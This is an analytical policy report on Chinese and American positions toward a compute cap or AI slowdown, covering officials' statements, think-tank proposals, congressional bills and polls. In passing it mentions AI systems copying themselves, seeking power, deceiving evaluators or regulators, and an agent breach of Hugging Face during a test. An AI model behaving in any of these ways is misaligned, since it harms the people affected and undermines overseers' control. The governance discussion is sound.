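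Guo gave a longer answer on Tuesday, when reporters asked about the American experts' warnings more generally. He said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to calibrate regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This is a different English translation of a sentence Xi had delivered two months earlier, in July. Guo added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. He had a chance to say whether China would consider slowing down and repeated Xi's line instead, so either the leadership had not settled on a position or it did not want to disclose one.

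The Global Times had been much harsher on Sunday, but it also discussed the slowdown itself. Its editors acknowledged that rapid progress had brought a risk of loss of control that all of humanity shares, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*. They objected that Amodei would first cut China off from key technology (卡脖子, or "grip by the throat", in the usual Chinese phrase) to widen the American lead, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. They argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely, so this kind of "pacing" had lost its meaning. In the English version quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, they accused him of wanting to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

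The Chinese commentary, which appeared in 北京日报 as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), opens by saying that Amodei's appeal seems to promote 反内卷, roughly "against ruinous competition". The Chinese government uses the same slogan for its campaign against price wars at home. The writer thus presents slowing down as a respectable aim that Amodei is using to disguise his real motives. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a separate Global Times report carried by People's Daily Online, also attacks his motives.

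Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a magazine essay on AI that same Sunday, though the Associated Press dates it to Saturday. He is very unlikely to have written it as a reply to Amodei's essay, because it appeared only a day later and its statistics run to June. It is therefore useful evidence of what a senior official thought before the American debate reached Beijing.

Chen listed six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces at length: threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. On technological monopoly, he accused "certain countries" of using their accumulated advantages, including core computing power, to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology and equipment. He was plainly referring to the United States, though he did not name it there.

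Chen's remedies would increase China's computing power. According to 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he wants more research on AI chips and faster construction of a national computing network. He called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and urged China to seize the initiative. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) leads with his demand for a system to prevent and control AI risks, but its headline does not mention that his security programme includes a larger supply of chips.

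The replies to Amodei therefore reject a slowdown combined with chip controls, but not a slowdown in itself. They still fall well short of offering to slow down if the controls were lifted. The Global Times, whose statements bind no one, came closest by implying that pacing might make sense if China were included. Chen gave independent reasons to keep building, and lifting the controls would remove only some of them.

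### Which limits fit these positions

A limit that allowed China less computing power than the United States would contradict nearly everything Chinese officials have said. This rules out a freeze at present levels and Amodei's version of coordination.

The ministry has already responded to a rule similar to national ceilings. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips that many of them could import. Guo accused Washington of creating hierarchies and depriving developing countries, "including China", of their right to technological progress, according to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. His response shows that China claims the rights of a developing country, which could lead it to demand a higher national ceiling than one based on its present share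 of chips. His objections may not apply to a ceiling that both sides negotiated, because Washington imposed this rule alone and applied stricter terms to China than to most countries.

Chinese commentators also object to limits on access. In *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, 胡 (2026) complained that Washington was using safety as a reason to keep American models from foreigners. In June the US Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and for a time barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. A pacing scheme that let American companies use powerful models internally while denying them to other countries would draw the same complaint.

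A ceiling on the compute used in each training run, the same for everyone, would be easier to reconcile with the demand for equal rules. It might also suit Beijing, because if core computing power is one of America's accumulated advantages, as Chen wrote, a common ceiling would make that advantage less useful for training frontier models. No Chinese official makes this argument in any of these texts.

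There are also strong reasons to think China would reject a ceiling. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop labs that Chinese commentators treat as proof of national success; 胡 praises DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models as achievements made despite the American chip blockade. A diplomat could also interpret an equal right to develop AI as a right that no ceiling may take away. China has made many promises to poorer countries, and it would be awkward to tell them that development had to stop at a level chosen with Washington. A higher ceiling that affected only the few largest training runs would cause less difficulty.

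China emphasizes open-source AI in the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 plan and the speeches by Xi and Fu, and this emphasis further complicates an agreement on limits. A cap on training would not stop a company from publishing a finished model, but the MIRI draft's stricter limit on further training would restrict what others could do with it. China would probably find that limit harder to accept than the cap on new training runs.

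Weaker measures fit China's published policy much better. China proposed risk tiers in 2023, and a compute threshold is one way to decide which models belong in the top tier. Incident alerts match its calls for emergency response, and limits on military use match what Fu said in New York. China could accept all of these without changing its published policy.

The texts imply that China would accept a cap only with equal treatment, a role for the UN and relief from technology controls. It seems least firm about the UN. Fu called the UN the main channel for governing AI, but Xi spoke only of its important role, and China has also founded WAICO and talked directly with the United States. A bilateral cap would fit poorly with Beijing's language about "true multilateralism", though the two countries could agree on it first and then take it to the UN.

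Relief from controls looks like the hardest condition for China to drop, because officials bring it up almost every time they discuss safety. When Vice President JD Vance warned against working with authoritarian regimes on AI in February 2025, the Foreign Ministry answered that China attaches great importance to AI safety and opposes overstretching national security, according to *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* in the Slovak magazine Trend. Xi paired the same two points seventeen months later. Still, China agreed to the September dialogue while controls remained in place, so relief was not a condition for talking. That does not show whether China would sign an actual limit under controls. The Chinese texts do not explain what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute, a question Lizzi Lee of the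 Asia Society Policy Institute raised in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Belief or positioning

All of this assumes that China's leaders mean what they say about safety, and there are reasons to think they do. They asked developers to keep AI under human control in 2023, well before the slowdown debate of 2026 gave them anything to gain from it. Their language has since become more specific. In 2026 Xi used the phrase "loss of control", which does not appear in the English texts of the 2023 Initiative or the 2025 plan. The government also addresses the subject at home. On the day of Guo's first reply to Amodei, Chinese authorities published a new version of their AI safety framework, with an updated list of risks and recommended safeguards. The ruling party also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, because it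 worries so much about controlling information.

On the other reading, the safety language is an easy way for China to win friends. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, so China can look responsible by calling for a framework that it knows the United States will refuse. It pairs the call with training places and weather systems for the countries whose support it wants. China also asks much more of the United States than of itself in these texts. The United States would give something up immediately by removing chip controls, while a promise to improve safeguards contains nothing another country could check.

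*How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen 2026), an opinion piece for AEI, supports this reading by citing an OpenAI report that accounts linked to China had covertly tried to influence American arguments about AI, including the fight over data centres. If Beijing directed this, it was encouraging opposition to American computing power while planning more of its own. But OpenAI builds data centres, so it benefits when people who oppose them look like foreign agents. Even if Beijing did direct the accounts, it could sincerely fear AI and still want its rival to have less of it.

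Official speeches cannot show whether China's government is sincere, because it would tell foreigners much the same thing either way. Comparing what officials tell different audiences is a somewhat better test. Chen wrote in Chinese for a domestic readership, and loss of control is not among his six headings. Most of the dangers he describes come from hostile people and countries using AI. This is evidence against the idea that fear of losing control of AI drives Chinese policy, although Chen is a spy chief whose job is to focus on hostile powers. The domestic safety framework is evidence for the idea, as it covers models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves.

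Most likely, the concern is real and Beijing also uses it for diplomatic advantage. Whether China would accept a compute cap, however, depends less on its leaders' sincerity than on the remedy they have in mind. Xi could believe everything he said in Shanghai and still refuse a cap, because he wants safeguards that keep up with rapid AI development. None of the officials quoted here has said what China would do if the safeguards fell behind.

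## What Chinese experts and state-linked institutes propose

On 28 September 2026, Liu Chong, an analyst at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), wrote that China and the United States need a shared understanding of when a developer should slow or stop training a model, a question the officials had not addressed. CICIR is a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. Two weeks earlier, Chen Yixin, who runs that ministry, had published an essay on the dangers of AI. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, relaying the Financial Times, noted that the essay did not ask Chinese companies to slow down.

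An analyst can raise a possibility like this with little risk to the government. If Washington reacts badly, Beijing can say that a scholar was giving his own opinion. Such writing may also influence policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses the researcher Matt Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the thinkers who inspire and frame Chinese policy before leaders decide on it. But an article in a state-linked outlet shows only that the author's superiors tolerated an idea, not that they adopted it. No Chinese official seems to have repeated Liu's point about halting training.

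### Graded risk instead of a fixed line

Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, in Vietnamese, and Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), in Korean, summarize Liu's article. They agree on the main points, but both retell a report in the South China Morning Post, so the exact wording is uncertain.

Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a permanent line between safe and unsafe. He would have the two countries track how the risk is changing and match each level of risk with a level of response. For that they need common definitions, and he gave three examples of what to define:

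- how much autonomy in a model counts as dangerous
- which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident
- when growing risk means that training should slow down or stop

In both accounts, these are questions for the two countries to settle, and Liu does not answer them. He says the scheme would not require either country to copy the other's AI policy or hand over its core technology or its models' parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. He wants a minimum of cooperation that can survive even if the technological rivalry gets worse.

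Liu distrusts fixed limits such as a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Even the MIRI draft, which proposes a ceiling, also restricts research because a fixed ceiling becomes less restrictive over time. Liu's objection applies much less to a ceiling that the two governments revise as the risk changes. A compute cap could be one of the responses in his system, perhaps reserved for its highest level. His scheme is closest to proposals that respond to changes in capability, such as the pause in *Plan A* or Amodei's waiting period after a large jump.

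Grading is difficult because someone has to judge each model. Suppose a Chinese lab finds that its new model can copy itself to other machines, and the agreed scale says that such a model should trigger a halt. The Americans would have to learn of the test, trust the result and agree that it met the definition, while the lab would have a strong reason to call the behaviour harmless. An inspector who enforces a FLOP cap has a simpler job, since he counts chips and days and doesn't have to judge the model. Liu's promise that nobody has to share parameters makes his scheme easier to accept but the grading harder to check.

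Liu would put part of the burden on American companies. Most of their leading models are closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download and examine them, and he wants the companies to volunteer more information about the risks. The demand is convenient for a Chinese analyst, since many Chinese labs publish their models, but it is reasonable because two governments can't respond jointly to a danger that only one company knows about. Publishing a finished model isn't enough either, because outsiders still can't see what the lab is training now.

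CICIR has no single position on red lines. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in HK01 that a multilateral framework could draw red lines or "cap" (封頂) the intensity of competition. Li was referring to rivalry in general, not specifically to compute. In the same article, Li asks China and the United States to help developing countries build computing infrastructure. Li's suggestions for the two governments themselves are modest. They would notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

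An essay that CICIR published in May, on the day Trump arrived in Beijing, has a more alarmed tone. According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States have the resources to bring other countries into an effective system of governance. That is an argument for a deal between the two countries, which any compute cap would need, but the newsletter's summary of the essay mentions no limit on development.

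### What the universities would negotiate

Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai have been more specific about what the two governments could agree on, and have deliberately kept their lists short. In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, talks about terminology and a way for the two governments to contact each other after an incident. A cap on training compute would be much more sweeping than any of these measures.

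Xiao argued in China-US Focus in March that the two countries already share many fears, including loss of control over military AI, but lack confidence in each other's restraint. These fears rarely lead to cooperation, she wrote, because each side first asks whether a proposal helps the other. If she is right, more evidence that AI is dangerous would do little by itself to make a cap acceptable, but a reliable way to check compliance might help a lot. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which she published in September, argues that the two countries could start cooperating without trust if they kept to practical steps.

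Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes building on the 2024 understanding that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun suggests bringing in the other nuclear powers and working out the details. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If such a ban is unrealistic where both governments already accept the principle of human control, a ban on large training runs looks even less likely. Sun told AFP in September that China worries about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technological development, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

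Cai Cuihong, at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, set three conditions that a cap would have to meet. China would exchange incident reports and testing methods with the United States but would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. Cai also wants the talks to cover only high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and to exclude civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services. Finally, Cai opposes letting a few technological powers run AI governance and shut out other countries. A jointly drafted cap could meet the first condition. The other two would be harder to meet, because nearly all the large training runs it would stop are for civilian models, and the MIRI draft gives China and the United States vetoes that no other country has.

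Three research assistants at the same centre connected the talks to American chip controls in CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They called chips the most "readily verifiable test" of whether either side is sincere. Outsiders can see whether Washington sells chips, but they would struggle to check whether a country is keeping a promise to develop AI responsibly. The researchers also thought China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains that it sees as unstable or insecure. If so, Beijing would have less reason to accept limits in exchange for relief from the controls, although it might still value that relief as a sign of respect.

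Two papers in a Peking University journal offer theoretical support for this caution. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against copying nuclear controls. They argue that the analogy overlooks how differently the two technologies work and spread, and that it treats today's world as a second Cold War in which only two countries matter. The criticism applies to the MIRI draft, which borrows from nuclear inspections and gives two countries the final word, though it does plan for other states to join. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, classifies relations between countries over AI by how large a risk is and how easily people can recognise it. He argues that where the two sides perceive a risk differently, they also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and in what precautions they take. His argument supports Liu's decision to begin with definitions.

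Agreeing on definitions takes time, though. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have discussed AI and security since October 2019. After fourteen meetings, each side has published three reports on the meaning of AI terms, according to the centre's collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). The participants are private experts used to talking to one another. Officials deciding when a model becomes dangerous would also have commercial and military advantage at stake, and the technology would probably change before they agreed.

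### The scientists who would slow down

Chinese scientists have gone further than the foreign-policy scholars. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This would have temporarily capped development, although the cap was set by capability and the letter gave no figure in FLOP.

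Zeng still holds this view. In an interview published in February 2026 by the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), he said that it would be better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could not return. He argued that the usual method of giving a model human values, training it on people's reactions to its answers, will very likely fail for a superintelligence. He called for an international body with the power to act, and said that the countries with the most advanced technology had a particular duty not to develop superintelligence blindly while there were no rules. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), has the headline "Better slow than sorry", which omits "slightly", and a note that the views are not necessarily the newspaper's.

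Other senior figures have also endorsed conditional limits. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was one of 25 experts who wrote a 2024 article in *Science*, as were Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. All three work at Tsinghua University, whose *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) translated the article for Chinese readers. The experts ask governments to be ready to halt development when a model shows worrying capabilities, and to write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Liu's graded responses, proposed two years later, look similar.

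The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, brought compute into the discussion. At the first, in England in October 2023, the participants asked governments to monitor large data centres and to require registration of models above a certain level of capability. In Beijing in March 2024, Yao, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed a statement with five red lines. No AI system should:

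1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious damage
5. mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

To keep developers behind these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. This is the clearest support for a compute-based rule from prominent Chinese experts, though the threshold would trigger registration rather than cap compute. The first red line might be stricter than a cap, because it covers the creation of new systems at least as capable as the old one, and companies already use their models to help build the next ones. In July 2025, participants at a later meeting in Shanghai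 asked for red lines that governments could verify.

It is unknown how many Chinese researchers agree with Zeng. There seems to be no recent survey of whether they, or the Chinese public, think AI development should slow down. The scientists who sign international statements are eminent, but they chose to attend meetings about catastrophic risk, so their signatures are weak evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba think.

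### How much Beijing listens

Foreign observers disagree about how to interpret these Chinese statements. MIRI, which wants a halt, collects such quotations as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. It quotes Zeng, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, saying that science has no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Xue, on the same panel, calling existing agreements fragmented. The quotations are useful, but a collection of promising signals will naturally leave out the Chinese experts who want to go faster. Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to ask about loss of control were also encouraged, as they report in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, but they had sought out people who shared their concern.

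Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, expects much less. In Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, he said that Beijing approaches AI safety through rivalry and will never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. He based this on Chen's essay. If he is right, a cap would fail because inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres, even if Beijing could accept the limit itself. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing regards AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and manageable through regulation. This view is a milder obstacle. It gives Beijing little reason to ration training, though Tse added that recent incidents and the speed of automated AI development had made the subject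 a higher priority.

The experts have a mixed record of influencing policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international work on AI safety. It called the network's creation a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks. But it judged that the government backed the network mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation. It named the Shanghai conference of July 2025 as an early test of the network's influence. The Action Plan China released there called for risk assessment, as the experts would have wanted, and for faster construction of data centres.

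In May, Xiao and Cai both asked for a channel through which the two governments could communicate about AI incidents, and in September Trump and Xi agreed to set one up. The scholars may have persuaded Beijing, or they may have known what officials were already preparing and helped to make it respectable. The channel does not restrict anyone's training. Zeng's proposal to slow down had been published seven months earlier, but when asked about slowing down that September, Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards instead.

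## What the United States government has said

President Trump responded to Amodei on 14 September 2026, the same day China's Foreign Ministry first did. He flatly rejected the idea of slowing down, which the Chinese spokesperson had avoided discussing. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His later statements are less consistent with one another.

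### The policy Trump set in 2025

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, days before China released its own. In it, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Like the Chinese plan, the American plan treats computing power as something to build. It recommends faster permits for data centres and stricter enforcement of the chip controls that Beijing objects to. It doesn't propose any limit on training.

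The plan does take some dangers seriously. It acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, and it recommends research on controlling these models and government tests for national security risks. Xi took much the same approach in Shanghai a year later.

The two governments disagree more sharply about international rules. In its plan, the American government complains that many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or come under Chinese influence. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Taken literally, his statement rules out a cap administered by the UN, but not one negotiated between Washington and Beijing. China seems less committed to a UN role than to its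 other aims, so this objection alone would not prevent a deal.

### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying in the same speech, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

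When Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, he probably meant AI in general, not the smarter-than-human system that researchers mean by the word. In the same speech, he announced that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Encouraging AI in general is still hard to combine with a limit on training compute.

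Trump sounded more flexible in November, after his party had lost both houses of Congress. In a CBS interview, he said "I don't mind guardrails" but added that he did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to bdnews24.com's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He did not describe any guardrail he would accept. *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Lautier's French account of the interview, reports that Trump expected the Justice Department to manage the risk, and that he had told the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison. Prosecutors normally act after somebody has broken a law, whereas a cap is meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

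Trump also claimed in the interview that China has no guardrails, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported. He was wrong, because China imposes binding duties on companies that offer generative AI to its public. But the claim suggests that he worries about rules that only one side follows, and a verified cap on both countries would partly address that worry.

At the UN, Trump promised to keep a large lead, which an equal cap would probably shrink. At other times he has spoken as if he only fears being in second place. No interviewer seems to have made him choose between these positions.

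Two days after the CBS interview, Bessent described what Washington wants from Beijing in prepared remarks in New York. He said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of the remarks, also quotes him as saying that the need for "new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances.

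That phrase is the most open-ended part of the offer. A later administration could describe a limit on training as risk management, but nothing Bessent listed would limit training. His warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences also makes it unlikely that he was hinting at a broader offer.

Trump then rejected most of the limits that earlier statements had left open. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", Anews reported. Kratsios had rejected control by international bodies, but Trump's second phrase is broader and would cover a cap agreed with China alone. He can't have meant every kind of control, because he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military operations. He also said that AI has "some bad elements" that people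 must manage very carefully. His administration's existing measures suggest that he means managing them through voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with leading companies.

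### The bill that would cap compute

Members of Congress have gone much further than the president. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

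The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department is running and has written safety rules. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations.

If Landes is right about the figure, the pause would cap training compute, though only temporarily and only in the United States. The cap would be ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An American company could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used, but not a new flagship model. However, Landes's article is a secondary account, and Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no figure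 in FLOP.

After the pause, licensing would replace the cap. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies would need a federal charter and government approval before releasing each advanced model. How long the pause lasted would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the new department and left it unstaffed would prolong the pause, while one who wanted to end it could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

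The permanent ban became narrower before the bill was introduced. The summary of 3 September defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. Under the later wording, a system that only equalled human performance would not meet the performance test, although it would still need approval.

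Sanders and Casar's bill would impose the American pause regardless of what China does. It would also have the United States pursue international agreements against superintelligence, and it names export controls as a way to prevent its development abroad. Beijing would resent the controls, though it could welcome the agreements. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

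Sanders had already tried to limit the hardware. In March he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. It would still let companies run the largest training job their existing chips allowed. The bill also shows how much of the support for limits comes from worries about jobs. The findings in the text published by the U.S. Congress list technology leaders' fortunes beside their predictions about replacing workers.

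### Thresholds and emergency powers

The bills with more support from both parties would not cap training. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could use this power to stop a training run, but only in response to a particular danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after an incident. It covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, if an operator has also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, and half utilisation, the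 cost test works out as follows:

$100 million ÷ $2 = 5 × 10^7 chip-hours

5 × 10^7 × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the 10^26 in other American rules, but it would rise as computing became cheaper. The bill also has a gap, because it does not cover unreleased systems or incidents in structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. That breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

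An older proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require models trained with more than 10^26 operations to undergo federal testing before release. The energy secretary could suggest a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Like the ceiling in the MIRI draft, the threshold would become less strict over time if nobody updated it.

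| Bill | What it would restrict | Compute figure | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI until safety rules exist | 10^25 operations, a temporary cap by Landes's account | In committee in both houses |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | New and upgraded AI data centres | No cap on training runs | Introduced March 2026, not passed |
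| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development that poses an imminent catastrophe | 10^26 operations, a threshold | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems in use, after an incident | $100 million of computing, a threshold | In a House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release without federal testing | 10^26 operations, a threshold | Not passed |

All these bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be more favorable to them. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a permanent ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For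 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names William Lawrence of Michigan, a newly elected Democrat, as another supporter of a pause.

Even a united Democratic party could not impose a cap over Trump's opposition. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate. Democrats are also unlikely to be united, because many prefer audits and testing to a ban.

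No member of Congress seems to have proposed a compute cap that would bind both countries. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, came closest when he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He did not ask for a limit on what either country trains, but his proposal would be a useful step towards a cap because inspections are the hardest part to negotiate.

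Opponents have mostly argued for dominance or for patience. *S.Res. 490*, introduced in the Senate in November 2025, affirms that the United States must achieve and maintain AI dominance. It did not move past the Foreign Relations Committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation. Neither statement expressly rules out a deal with China, but a senator who takes dominance literally would vote against a cap that was equal for both countries.

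### What an American signature is worth

A president can commit the United States in two main ways, by treaty or by executive agreement. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The incoming Democrats would need eleven Republicans to reach 67, even if every Democrat voted in favour. An executive agreement doesn't need a two-thirds vote. The president makes it on his own authority, or Congress authorises it with ordinary majorities in both houses.

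Trump could therefore sign an executive agreement with Xi at a summit. If he signed it on his own authority, a successor could drop it just as easily after his term ends in January 2029. China saw this happen with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, to which it was a party. President Obama joined the deal without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

An early American exit would hurt China more if the cap came with inspections. By then China would have shown American inspectors where its chips are and perhaps held back its best labs. The United States would still have its larger stock of chips and could, within weeks, start a training run that the cap had forbidden. A voluntary cap without inspectors would expose less, but Beijing would have little way of knowing whether American companies obeyed it.

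A treaty would give Beijing more reassurance, mainly because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which implies support from both parties. It would not remove the risk of withdrawal, since presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did in 2019 with a treaty with Russia on nuclear missiles. Congress would probably still have to pass the domestic law that binds companies.

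Beijing might gain the most from an agreement that Congress approved by simple majorities, together with a law limiting the training compute of American companies. A later president could still leave the agreement, but the limit on companies would stay until Congress repealed it. Trump may be better placed than a Democrat to win Republican votes for either measure, if he wanted to, but so far he has given Republicans reasons to vote no.

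### Public opinion

Most Americans do not share Trump's enthusiasm for rapid AI development. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

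These answers do not show support for a compute cap, because none of the reported questions was about one. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want protection for workers, safety tests or fewer data centres nearby. The questions also left out the conditions that would matter most in a negotiation, such as whether China accepted the same limit and whether inspectors could enter American data centres. Support could fall substantially once people heard the terms.

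A December 2025 survey, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, gave voters a choice closer to the real trade-off. Eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" can mean testing as easily as a limit on training compute. Only 24% wanted Congress to oversee AI and only 11% wanted the president to, though a treaty would need both.

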